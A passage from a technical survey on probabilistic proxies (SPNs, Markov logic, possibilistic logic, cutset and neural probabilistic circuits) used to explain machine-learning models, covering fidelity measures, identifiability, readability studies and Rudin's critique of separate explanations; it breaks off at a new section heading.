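A direct comparison would fit rules, a tree, an SPN and an MLN to the same factorization's predictions for the same pairs of entities, then test them on other pairs. The rules could serve as the MLN's formulas, so that any difference between the rules and the MLN would come from the weights. The SPN could learn from facts sampled according to the factorization's scores.

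Another way to build the SPN, based on an idea from latent variable distillation, is to sort the pairs into, say, 100 clusters using the vectors the factorization already has for them. Each cluster would become one branch of a sum node, and each leaf would hold the average score of one relation in one cluster. With 4,111 relations, this gives 411,100 leaves, compared with 41 million in the exact circuit for 10,000 pairs. Rotating the factorization's coordinates wouldn't change the clusters, because rotation preserves the distances between vectors, but stretching the coordinates could. Any further training should use samples from the factorization, since training on the newspaper facts would reward the SPN for correcting the factorization's mistakes.

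Fitting each proxy directly to the newspaper facts would also be useful. If this version matched the factorization as closely as the original proxy does, the proxy's fidelity would come from what both models had learned from the newspapers, and the proxy would reveal little about the factorization in particular.

### What to compare

The simplest measure is the share of yes-or-no answers on which the proxy and the original agree, but it is nearly useless when almost every answer is "no". In a table with 10,000 pairs, the 39,864 true facts from 2015 would fill about 0.1% of the cells, so a proxy that always answered "no" would agree with the factorization 99.9% of the time. Precision and recall avoid this problem but still depend on thresholded answers.

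Comparing average probabilities one relation at a time can also mislead. Suppose a proxy for the professor table gets the marginal probabilities right, 0.20 for "professor at" and 0.38 for "employee at", but treats the two relations as independent. It then gives "professor and employee" a probability of 0.076 instead of 0.18. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.15, but comparing the marginals would show no error.

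The divergence from the original table to the proxy can be infinite even when the proxy rules out only a rare case. For example, the hard rule "professors are employees" gives a probability of zero to the "professor only" case, which covers only 2% of pairs. In the opposite direction, the divergence would not count this omission but would increase for cases that the proxy makes too probable. A fidelity study should therefore state the direction and also report a bounded measure such as squared disagreement.

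A proxy that matches a model perfectly on the available data may still differ from it when the input changes. Suppose the factorization predicts "employee at" from "paid by", the proxy predicts it from "professor at", and in the data those two relations hold for exactly the same pairs. The two models agree on every pair until someone removes "paid by" but leaves "professor at". With a factorization, one could test for this by deleting a fact about a pair, recomputing that pair's vector while keeping the relation vectors fixed, and seeing which scores change. The proxy would predict from the same reduced set of facts. The change from "coach" to "employee" was an informal test of this kind, and Chlenski and colleagues' sentence deletions were a more systematic one.

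### Proxies that generalise differently

A proxy may also stop matching the original on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets, where each closing bracket must match the right opening one. They then simplified the transformers' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or clustering the vectors. Finally, they compared each simplified version with its original.

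Friedman and colleagues used decompositional extraction, deriving simplified proxies from transformers' internal parts. The proxies were more faithful on inputs similar to the training data than on inputs with new kinds of structure. Sometimes the original handled the new structures correctly and the proxy didn't, and sometimes the proxy did better. The second kind of mismatch is just as unfaithful and may be more dangerous, because anyone relying on the proxy would expect the original to succeed where it fails. Decompositional extraction therefore doesn't prevent proxies from being unfaithful on new structures.

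For the 2015 factorization, this kind of generalisation could be tested by holding back every pair that has a certain combination of relations, such as "professor at" with "trip to", and measuring fidelity on those pairs separately. Holding back randomly chosen pairs would be an easier test and would not measure this generalisation, because those pairs resemble the ones used for fitting.

### When several proxies fit equally well

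*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general as surrogate models, and defines the error of a surrogate *e* as

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(M),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here *q* is a question about the original model *M*, *q*(*M*) is the true answer, *S*ₑ(*q*) is the surrogate's answer, and *D* measures the difference. The distribution μ determines how much each question counts. Label agreement, divergence and tests with altered inputs all fit this formula, with different questions or a different *D*.

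The residual risk is the lowest error that any surrogate in a family can achieve. If it is high, the family can't describe the model well. But an experiment measures only the surrogate that training found, which may be far from the best. Before latent variable distillation, someone might have concluded from the performance of large circuits that circuits could not represent images well, when much of the problem was the training. Similarly, if an SPN did poorly in an extended version of the 2015 experiment, the cause might be its training rather than a high residual risk.

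Even a low error may not single out one surrogate. The paper calls an explanation task identifiable if only one surrogate achieves it, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. The professor example isn't identifiable, because the groups in the second circuit can change size without changing any of the table's probabilities. No question about the two relations can therefore show which groups are right. An MLN has the same problem if it contains the rules "professors are employees" and "employees are professors" and also includes each relation as a separate formula. Weight can then move from one rule to the other without changing any probability, if the weights on the two relations change to compensate.

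Asking more questions makes sense when the answers can separate the proxies, as deleting "paid by" does for two proxies that agree on all the original data. For the professor circuits, the only option is to restrict which circuits are allowed, for instance to those that split on named relations. If several explanations still fit the evidence equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

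The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper gives a similar demonstration with a BERT model whose weights were random. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal vectors to predict, to some extent, whether a film review was positive. The paper therefore recommends repeating an analysis on randomised versions of the model.

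This check would suit the rules from 2015. There are almost 17 million possible rules with one relation on each side, and only about ten true facts per relation, so some strong-looking rules are likely to arise by chance. One could train 20 factorizations on shuffled facts and extract rules from each. If "move to ⇒ contained by" scored higher than every rule from all 20, the probability of this happening by chance would be at most 1 in 21, or about 0.048. This would show that the pattern is unlikely to be a product of the search, but it wouldn't measure the rule's fidelity, since a proxy can also describe a randomised model faithfully.

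## Can people read them?

People can usually read a single formula in a Markov logic network (MLN), but its weight can mislead them about what the network predicts. The problem with sum-product networks (SPNs) is that most of their nodes have no names. Researchers have tried to make both kinds of network easier to read. They have also asked people to rate explanations of MLN predictions, but nobody in those studies had to predict a model's answers or find its mistakes.

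### Why a formula's weight can mislead

Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Explanations using Markov Logic* (2019), express a common view: MLNs are interpretable because they consist of logical formulas, which people find easy to understand. Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2015), in *Encoding Markov Logic Networks in Possibilistic Logic*, object that a formula often makes sense only in combination with the others. One of their examples has three formulas:

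- antarctic birds are birds (a hard rule);
- birds fly (weight 10);
- antarctic birds don't fly (weight 5).

The MLN predicts that antarctic birds almost certainly fly, though anyone who reads the last formula would expect the opposite. An antarctic bird that flies violates only the formula with weight 5, while one that doesn't fly violates the formula with weight 10. The odds that it flies are therefore *e*⁵, or about 148 to 1. The odds for other birds are about 22,000 to 1, so the last formula only makes flight less likely.

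The same thing happens in MLNs learned from data. *Induction of Interpretable Possibilistic Logic Theories from Relational Data* (Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert, 2017) shows part of an MLN learned from records of a university computer science department. In this part, someone who is only a student is about six times as probable as someone who is only a professor, although the weights of −5.11 for "student" and 5.11 for "professor" suggest that professors are far more common. The reason is a third formula, with a weight of −12.01, that is true of everyone except students with no faculty post. Someone who is only a professor therefore gets a total of 5.11 − 12.01 = −6.90, while someone who is only a student gets −5.11.

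Three formulas are few enough to work through by hand. In a larger MLN, many formulas can interact like this. Kuželka and colleagues say these interactions make it almost impossible for experts to adjust a learned network manually.

### Possibilistic logic

Their alternative is possibilistic logic, where each formula has a weight λ between 0 and 1. The weight means that no world that violates the formula has a probability above 1 − λ. If a world violates several formulas, the strictest limit gives its probability:

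$$P(\omega) = 1 - \max\{\lambda_i : \omega \text{ violates } \alpha_i\}$$

Four formulas reproduce the professor table.

| Formula | Weight | Highest probability of any world that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors are employees | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Not a professor | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Not an employee | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A contradiction, which every world violates | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A pair that is both a professor pair and an employee pair violates every formula except the first, and the strictest of those limits is 0.18. Each limit holds regardless of the other formulas, unlike the MLN's weight of 3.30 on the same rule.

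These weights still aren't percentages of pairs. "Not a professor" has a weight of 0.82, but 80% of pairs are not professor pairs. The two numbers differ because the weight limits the probability of each world separately, not their total probability. With many variables, most worlds have tiny probabilities, so most weights are close to 1 and only their order is easy to interpret.

Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2016), in *Stratified Knowledge Bases as Interpretable Probabilistic Models*, use the term stratified knowledge base for a set of formulas in which only the order matters. To answer a question, a program adds the known facts and ignores the lowest-ranked formulas until no contradiction remains. Their example is also about birds:

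| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| Birds that aren't antarctic fly | 1 |
| Antarctic birds don't fly | 1 |
| Birds aren't antarctic | 0.9375 |
| Flying things are birds | 0.875 |
| Things aren't birds | 0.8125 |

Suppose we know that Tweety is an antarctic bird. This contradicts "birds aren't antarctic", so the program ignores that formula and everything below it. The two formulas that remain imply that Tweety doesn't fly, and the user can see the proof. An expert who knows that albatrosses live in Antarctica can simply delete "antarctic birds don't fly". (The program then has to recheck any earlier simplifications, and refit the weights if the user wants probabilities.)

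Readers can still misread such a list. In this example, only 43% of flying things are birds, although "Flying things are birds" sounds like a claim about most of them. The formula is correct only about the most probable single world, which is what a MAP query returns. Flying birds have a probability of 0.1875, all in one world, while flying things that aren't birds have a total probability of 0.25, split equally between an antarctic and a non-antarctic world.

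### Are the possibilistic versions shorter?

An exact possibilistic translation of an MLN can be exponentially larger than the MLN. Kuželka and colleagues therefore also offer translations that are correct only when the user supplies a few known facts. For an MLN with four formulas about smoking and friendship, the translation for up to four known facts has nine formulas. One of the new formulas, "if two people smoke, at least one of them has cancer", ranks above "smokers have cancer". Users are meant to keep the MLN for predictions and read the translation to check the MLN's assumptions, so the translation is itself a proxy for the MLN.

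*Learning Possibilistic Logic Theories from Default Rules* (2016) builds a proxy for a Markov logic network from examples of the network's answers to MAP queries. The resulting theories performed about as well as decision trees and contained about half as many literals (statements or negated statements).

Possibilistic theories can also be learned directly from data. In *Interpretable Encoding of Densities using Possibilistic Logic*, Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2016) compared some theories learned this way with Markov networks, which are MLNs without logical variables.

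| Dataset | Variables | Possibilistic rules | Total literals | Markov network formulas | Total literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 16 | 121 | 363 | 135 | 254 |
| MSNBC | 17 | 258 | 1,153 | 136 | 289 |
| Plants | 69 | 632 | 4,523 | 2,322 | 4,713 |

The possibilistic theories were longer on two of the three datasets, so the argument for them depends on what their weights mean. Cutting the theories to a tenth of their length usually did little harm to their MAP predictions, but on NLTCS the shortened theory could only predict that everything was false.

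The possibilistic logic theories made better MAP predictions than the Markov networks when few facts were known, and slightly worse predictions when many facts were known. Kuželka and colleagues attribute this to the theories' coarser approximation of the distribution. In their 2017 paper, they add that MLNs can combine many weak pieces of evidence better than possibilistic logic can. This could be a disadvantage in a proxy for a matrix factorization, whose scores are sums of many small contributions.

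The 2017 method learns formulas with variables, so it can express rules like the birthplace rule. For the computer science department, it produced 18 weighted rules, such as "anyone who advises a student is a faculty member." It also produced 116 hard constraints, which a reader would also need to read to know everything the theory implies.

### Do people reason this way?

None of these papers reports a test with readers. For people without training in logic, Kuželka and colleagues suggest turning the theories into default rules, which allow exceptions. In their example from the Plants data, plants found in New Mexico are usually also found in Texas.

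Psychologists have found some support for this form. Three experiments in *Is human reasoning about nonmonotonic conditionals probabilistically coherent?* suggest that people treat if-then rules as having exceptions and withdraw conclusions when they learn more. Benferhat, Bonnefon and da Silva Neves (2005), in *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies*, tested 13 patterns of inference and found support for the psychological relevance of property inheritance, where an unusual member of a class keeps the class's other typical properties.

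Stratified knowledge bases don't always preserve property inheritance. If "birds have wings" ranked below "birds aren't antarctic", the program wouldn't apply it to Tweety and would draw no conclusion about wings. Logicians call this the drowning effect. Someone reading the rules would probably expect the program to conclude that Tweety has wings.

### Explaining a single MLN prediction

Al Farabi and colleagues instead explain one prediction at a time. A formula's weight is fixed, but its influence varies between predictions. For example, an MLN might give "people with a fever have flu" more weight than "people with a cough have flu", but if a patient has a cough and no fever, only the cough formula helps explain a diagnosis of flu.

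Their 2019 method measures how much each formula changes the log-odds of a fact. It counts how many of the formula's groundings are true if the fact is true, subtracts the number that are true if the fact is false, and multiplies the difference by the formula's weight. The results for "employee at" in the professor example are as follows.

| Known fact | Professor rule | "Employee at" formula | Total | Probability of employee |
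|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3.30 | −1.10 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Not a professor | 0 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0.25 |

The professor rule has no influence on non-professors because it is true of them whether or not they are employees. These numbers are easier to interpret than the weights alone because they add up to the prediction.

When some relevant facts are unknown, the method fills them in by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one unknown fact at a time according to its probability given all the others. It then averages each formula's influence over the samples. These averages no longer add up to exactly the log-odds of the prediction. If we don't know whether someone is a professor, for example, they add up to about −0.44, while the log-odds of being an employee are −0.49.

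### Why the 2021 method uses groups of formulas

Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues, in *Interpretable Explanations for Probabilistic Inference in Markov Logic* (2021), define a formula's importance differently:

$$I(f,Q) = \mathbb{E}[n_f \mid Q] - \mathbb{E}[n_f]$$

Here *n*_f is 1 if the ground formula *f* is true and 0 otherwise, and both averages take the known facts as given. The difference is how fast the logarithm of *Q*'s probability would rise if the formula's weight increased. This sensitivity isn't the same as the formula's contribution. For a known professor, the professor rule and the "employee at" formula both have an importance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, although one raises the log-odds by 3.30 and the other lowers them by 1.10.

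Computing these averages exactly requires marginal inference, which is #P-hard in general for MLNs. Gibbs sampling can also take extremely long to converge when one fact appears in many ground formulas, as often happens in large domains. If the sampler stops too early, the ranking of formulas is unreliable.

The researchers therefore replace the full MLN with several small groups of ground formulas, called coalitions. To build them, a program learns a vector for each object from the objects that appear with it in true formulas, then clusters objects with similar vectors. It samples objects from each cluster and leaves out any formula that closely resembles one already in the coalition. Each coalition acts as a small MLN, on which Gibbs sampling is faster. The program then combines the rankings from all the coalitions, giving less weight to coalitions with large importance scores.

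Each group is a proxy for the full MLN. Al Farabi and colleagues would ideally weight each group by how closely it matches the full MLN, but computing the full distribution is intractable, so they instead tested how well a model could predict the correct class from the top-ranked features alone. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews, decide whether COVID tweets contained useful information, and pick out newsgroup posts about cars.

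They compared the method with LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's answers near one input, and SHAP, which uses approximate Shapley values. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Task | Groups of formulas | Full MLN | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Tweets | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

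The grouped method did best on every task. Part of its lead over LIME and SHAP may come from the links the MLN used, such as two reviews having the same author, because LIME and SHAP used only words. The links don't explain the grouped method's lead over explanations from the full MLN, which used them too.

### What the user studies measured

The 2019 study had about 60 participants, all students with some knowledge of machine learning. One group rated LIME's explanations and the other rated the MLN's. Neither group knew which method it was rating. The explanations covered two tasks on Yelp reviews, detecting spam and judging sentiment when some words were missing.

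For spam, participants saw the five most important formulas translated into English. They rated the MLN explanations higher and said these explanations helped them more in understanding the classifier, trusting it and applying what they had learned to new reviews. They did not classify any new reviews, so the study measured their confidence rather than their ability.

The study's statistical test used a question about the amount of explanation, in which Al Farabi and colleagues scored "would like more" as 1, "would like less" as 2 and "the right amount" as 3. The average was 2.22 for the MLN and 1.63 for LIME (*p* = 0.03). Someone who wants more explanation isn't obviously less satisfied than someone who wants less, so the size of this difference depends on an arbitrary choice of scores. The comparison is also between two models, because in the spam task LIME was explaining a support vector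 machine rather than an MLN.

In a 2021 study, 50 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course rated 12 explanations from 1 to 5. Each student saw explanations from the grouped method, the full MLN or LIME. The researchers left out SHAP because its explanations look similar to LIME's. Students preferred the grouped method. They rated the relational information in its explanations 4.42 on average and the individual words 3.84, a statistically significant difference.

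They didn't read any relational formulas, however. The display averaged the formulas' importance into one number between 0 and 1, which showed how strongly links to other texts supported the prediction. The result suggests that people value knowing that related texts matter, but it provides no evidence that they can read an MLN.

### Nodes without names

Most nodes in an SPN don't correspond to a named feature, so a reader has to infer what they mean, and these inferences can be unreliable. For example, the second professor circuit has two unnamed groups, and someone might reasonably label the one with 80% professor pairs and 90% employee pairs "academic staff".

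But the table doesn't determine the group's size. If the group contained 40% of all pairs instead of a quarter, only half of its pairs would be professor pairs, and just 3% of the pairs outside it would be employee pairs, so "employees" would be a better label. When the group is at its smallest, the right label is "professors". All three circuits describe the original factorization's answers equally well, so the factorization may contain nothing that corresponds to any of these groups. Training might produce any of the three circuits, depending on its starting values.

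### Turning an SPN into a tree

Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, try to remove the unnamed nodes. Their algorithm, ExSPN, converts an SPN into a tree of context-specific independences. It has five steps:

1. Convert the SPN to a standard form, which can square its size.
2. Send each training example down the branch of each sum node that gives it the highest value.
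3. Remove the sum nodes and connect the product nodes into a tree. Each product node lists the groups of variables that are independent there.
4. Train a small classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict which examples went down each branch. Use its most important features as the branch's label.
5. If the tree is too large, remove branches that few examples reach.

In one example, the variables are whether a student studied for an exam, wrote it and passed it. The branch labelled "didn't write" leads to a node where all three variables are independent. On the other branch, studying and passing depend on each other.

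The labels are approximations. The number of parameters needed to describe exactly which examples belong to a branch could grow exponentially with the number of variables, so ExSPN uses a few important features instead. The tree also leaves out the SPN's probabilities, so a reader can see that two variables are related but not how strongly.

ExSPN doesn't remove the ambiguity of the hidden groups either, so the same table can produce two different trees. When one group in the professor circuit contains a quarter of pairs, step 2 sends all the professor pairs to that group and all the others elsewhere, so the label is "professor at". If the group contains 40% of pairs, step 2 also sends it the pairs with employees who aren't professors, and the best label is "employee at".

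### How much smaller is the tree?

The full tree isn't much simpler than the SPN, because it normally has one rule for each product node. Karanam and colleagues shortened the list of rules by keeping only those that applied to enough examples and had accurate enough labels. They compared the remaining rules with association rules mined directly from the data.

| Dataset | All rules | Rules kept | Association rules |
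|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 39 | 14 | 10,704 |
| Plants | 342 | 23 | 1,043 |
| MSNBC | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Abalone | 194 | 4 | 730 |
| Pregnancy study | 104 | 31 | 21 |

Four rules are easy to read, but for Abalone they leave out 190 others, so they describe only part of the SPN. The rules kept for Plants averaged about six conditions each, compared with fewer than two for the association rules.

To check whether ExSPN's rules were correct, Karanam and colleagues trained SPNs on data from three small Bayesian networks with known independences. ExSPN got 10 of 12, 10 of 12 and 22 of 25 rules right. One of the wrong rules was that burglaries and earthquakes are independent once an alarm has sounded. In fact, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

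The clinical example uses eight variables from a study of first-time mothers. The tree first splits on gestational diabetes. Among women without it, body mass index is independent of the other variables. Among women with it, body mass index depends on age, race and education. A medical expert, David Haas, confirmed these independences, but he is also an author of the paper. Karanam and colleagues otherwise measured only the size and correctness of the rules and did not test whether other people could understand the tree.

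### Comparing rules with probability tables

Sánchez and colleagues thought non-experts would find conditional probability tables less intuitive than rules, but they didn't test this. The experiments on default rules show that people can reason with exceptions, and the MLN studies show that students like explanations that mention relationships, but neither kind of study compared rules with tables.

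A direct test could describe the same original model to several groups of people, using rules for one group and a Bayesian network, an MLN or an ExSPN tree for the others. Participants would predict the model's answers for new cases and look for a planted error, such as "move to ⇒ contained by". Their accuracy and speed would show how well they could read each description, regardless of how they rated it.

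## Should the probabilistic model be part of the system it explains?

A probabilistic model that helps produce a system's answers describes its own step correctly by construction, because it doesn't have to imitate another model. Researchers have built such systems for pictures and videos, usually with a neural network that recognises named features and a probabilistic circuit that performs inference over them. The neural network remains as opaque as before.

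### The objection to separate proxies

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using separate proxies in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. She writes that a proxy can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. A proxy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

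Two approaches partly address the risk that a separate proxy misrepresents the model it explains. Users can run both models on the same case and ignore the proxy when the answers differ. A proxy can also describe only part of a model but describe that part correctly, as do the sound rules that Morris and Horrocks found for graph neural networks.

Rudin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a proxy may use different features from the original even when it gives the same answers. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Most such programs use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A proxy could therefore reproduce their predictions with a rule about race even if the originals never use race. Rudin thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear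 model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear proxy could attribute to race an effect that comes from age.

She suggests calling such proxies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That term fits the 2015 rules and tree, which show which relations the factorization predicts together but not how it calculates its scores.

Her alternative is to let a readable model make the decisions. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. But her claim that readable models usually do as well as opaque ones is mainly about data with meaningful features, such as age. A single pixel means almost nothing, so systems for images need a way to turn pixels into named features.

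### A cutset network that answers questions about videos

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on explainable AI in 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its three strategies: modifying neural networks to learn more explainable features, training models with a readable structure, and inferring a separate readable model from a black box's behaviour. They see an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, and illustrate it with a "notional" graph. Rudin objects that the graph isn't based on data, and that on many real problems the tension doesn't exist.

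One of the programme's 11 development teams, led by the University of Texas at Dallas, worked on tractable probabilistic models. In 2023, Roy, Nourani and colleagues, in *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models*, described a system that answers questions such as "Does the person cut a carrot?" It has two layers:

1. An image network, GoogLeNet, looks at each frame separately and scores a list of possible actions, objects and places. The list has 28 labels for cooking videos and 57 for videos of experiments in a wet lab.
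2. A cutset network (a decision tree with a tree-shaped Bayesian network at the end of each branch) uses these scores to find the most probable combination of true labels.

The cutset network's probabilities change from frame to frame because small classifiers, such as logistic regressions, calculate them from GoogLeNet's scores. Suppose GoogLeNet gives "carrot" and "orange" similar scores but gives "cut" and "cutting board" high scores. If people in the training videos mostly cut carrots on boards and oranges on plates, the cutset network can select "carrot".

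Roy and colleagues trained the cutset network on the true labels, so it learns to correct GoogLeNet rather than copy it. A similar layer on top of the 2015 factorization might improve its predictions but would hide errors such as "move to ⇒ contained by".

Inference in the cutset network is exact and takes linear time for a single frame. But activities usually last for many frames, so the full system also makes each frame's labels depend on those of the frame before. This makes exact inference over a whole video NP-hard, so the system uses particle filtering. It keeps 100 guesses about the labels so far, extends each guess by sampling labels for the next frame, and estimates probabilities from all of them. The explanations shown to users come from these samples, so the full system loses some of the exactness that makes cutset networks attractive.

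If the system finds the activity, it returns "yes" and marks the relevant parts of the video. Otherwise, it returns "no" and shows near matches, such as someone taking a peeler from a drawer when the question was about a knife. In both cases, it lists the most probable combinations of action, object and place, with a separate score for each component.

The table shows the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels that are both predicted and true, divided by the number that are predicted or true.

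| Videos | GoogLeNet alone | Cutset network, single frames | Cutset network, over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| Wet lab | 0.630 | 0.756 | 0.831 |

The improvement is large for the wet lab and tiny for cooking, where the single-frame version did slightly worse than GoogLeNet alone. Roy and colleagues suggest that the lab's bottles and test tubes are hard for GoogLeNet to tell apart, which leaves more mistakes to correct. Both results are rough because the test sets contained only three cooking videos and one wet-lab video.

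### What the user study measured

Roy and colleagues tested the explanations on 80 people recruited online, almost all of them without a technical background. Each person answered 20 yes-or-no questions about four cooking videos. Everyone could watch the videos and see the system's answers, and half also saw its explanations. The researchers chose questions so that the system was right exactly 80% of the time, because it would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

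People who saw explanations answered 9.7% of questions wrongly, compared with 13.1% for those who didn't, and took about half as long. Both differences were statistically significant. The paper gives the times as seconds per question, but 20 questions at that speed wouldn't fit into the sessions, so only the ratio is informative.

The published breakdown of right and wrong answers shows where the improvement came from.

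| Outcome | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the system's answer when it was right | 93% | 88% |
| Rejected the system's answer when it was wrong | 78% | 81% |

All of the improvement came from people accepting correct answers more often. People with explanations caught slightly fewer of the system's mistakes, though this difference was not significant. Roy and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people trust the system appropriately, but they didn't design the study to measure automation bias, the tendency to trust a system just because it seems intelligent. The result is discouraging for debugging because it provides no evidence that the explanations helped anyone spot an error.

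The study also can't show whether a cutset network was a good choice, because both groups saw the same system's answers and nobody saw explanations from a different kind of model. Some of the time saved probably came from buttons that jumped to the relevant segments of the video. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that GoogLeNet's labels alone could supply such segments, although they expect them to be worse.

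Still, this test was more informative than the studies of Markov logic explanations, because it measured how well people performed a task instead of how much they liked what they saw.

### Neural probabilistic circuits

*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to image classification. It builds on concept bottleneck models, in which a neural network first predicts named concepts, such as "red", and a simple, usually linear layer then predicts the class from these concepts alone. Chen and colleagues replace this layer with a sum-product network over the class and a few attributes, such as a traffic sign's colour, shape, symbol and text.

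The neural network gives a probability for each value of each attribute. The circuit gives the probability of each class for every combination of values. The system then takes a weighted average:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P_{\text{circuit}}(y \mid a)\,\prod_k P_{\text{network}}(a_k \mid x)$$

where *x* is the picture, *y* is the class and *a* is a combination of attribute values. Say the network gives a sign probabilities of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, and 0.8 for a slash and 0.2 for an arrow. The calculation for "no entry" might then be as follows.

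| Attributes | Probability from the network | "No entry" given these attributes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, slash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.684 |
| Red, arrow | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Blue, slash | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Blue, arrow | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to about 0.72. The system's main explanation is the combination that contributes most, here a red sign with a slash. For a wrong prediction, it can also search for changes to the attribute probabilities that would lead to the correct class. In one test, the system had to add two handwritten digits and answered 11 instead of 16. Changing the second digit from 4 to 9 corrected the answer.

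The formula assumes that the attributes contain everything relevant to the class and that they are independent once the picture is known. Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that the system's error is at most the sum of the network's errors on the individual attributes plus twice the circuit's error.

They built some circuits by running LearnSPN on labelled examples. They built others by writing down rules, such as "a red, circular sign with a slash means no entry", and weighting each rule by how often it held in the data. They then trained the network and the circuit together. The table shows the percentage of test pictures each system classified correctly.

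| Task | Ordinary neural network | Concept bottleneck model | Learned circuit | Circuit from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits | 99.1 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Faces | 37.0 | 16.6 | 33.7 | 31.7 |
| Animals | 93.4 | 82.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

As Rudin would predict, the readable step does not reduce accuracy on digits and traffic signs, where the attributes practically define the class. On animals, the better of the two circuits is six percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, perhaps because four attributes (colour, surface, body and limbs) leave out details that help to distinguish 50 kinds of animal.

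The number of attributes also has to stay small. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) show that the computation needed for a prediction grows with the number of combinations of attribute values. Five digits have 100,000 combinations. A system with 4,111 yes-or-no relations, as in the 2015 experiment, could never use the formula directly.

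### Passing on a person's corrections

Named attributes let a person correct the system. In a standard concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even if the correction makes them much more or less likely. A model with a joint distribution over the concepts can update the others in response.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) does this with a mixture of unnamed groups, and the concepts are independent within each group. The neural network calculates each group's weight and concept probabilities for each picture. The second professor circuit has the same form, so we can use it to illustrate the update. If someone corrects "employee at" to "yes", we multiply each group's weight by its probability of "employee at", which gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.75 × 0.207 = 0.155. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 0.59 and 0.41.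 Only the first group contains professors, so the probability of "professor at" rises from 0.20 to 0.59 × 0.8, or about 0.47. This is the exact conditional probability, and calculating the new weights took only one multiplication per group and a rescaling.

On a dataset of bird photographs, Park's model identified 72.4% of birds correctly, compared with 67.5% for a standard concept bottleneck model. On all four datasets tested, correcting concepts improved its predictions more than it improved those of the competing models. But the groups have no names, so it may be unclear why correcting one concept changed another.

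*Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) avoids unnamed groups by building the circuit from a causal graph, which someone has to supply or learn from data. When a person corrects an attribute, the circuit updates the attribute's effects but not its causes. If the professor example had a causal arrow from "professor at" to "employee at", correcting "employee at" would leave the circuit's probability of "professor at" at 0.20. That would be right if the question were what happens when a university hires someone. But correcting a misread picture adds information without changing the world, and learning about an effect normally changes the probability of its causes.

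The method nevertheless worked well in tests on five datasets. On ordinary pictures, it did about as well as five competing models. On pictures that differed from the training data, such as ones altered to fool the network, it was substantially more accurate than the others, however many attributes were corrected.

### Rules that the output cannot break

A circuit can also guarantee that a neural network's output obeys given rules. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with a probabilistic circuit *q* and multiply it by a circuit *c* that is 0 for forbidden outputs and 1 otherwise, as Loconte and colleagues did for impossible triples:

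$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

Here *Z* is the total over all outputs. If the two circuits divide up the variables in compatible ways, computing *Z* exactly takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.

For example, suppose *q* gives a pair a probability of 0.9 for "professor at" and 0.6 for "employee at", independently. The rule that professors are employees excludes the "professor only" case, which has a probability of 0.36. Dividing the other three cases by the remaining 0.64 gives 0.84 for both relations, 0.09 for "employee only" and 0.06 for neither.

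In one experiment, networks had to find the route with the lowest total weight across maps from the video game Warcraft II. An ordinary image network produced a connected path 56.9% of the time and matched the correct route 55.0% of the time. With the new layer, every output was a valid path and 78.2% matched the correct route.

Like the sound rules of Morris and Horrocks, these rules hold for every possible input, but people impose them rather than discover them in a trained network. A reader can rely on them without measuring fidelity. But they don't explain why the system chose one valid route over another, because a neural network sets the weights in *q* for each map. The system also enforces a rule just as strictly when the rule is incorrect.

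### The network underneath

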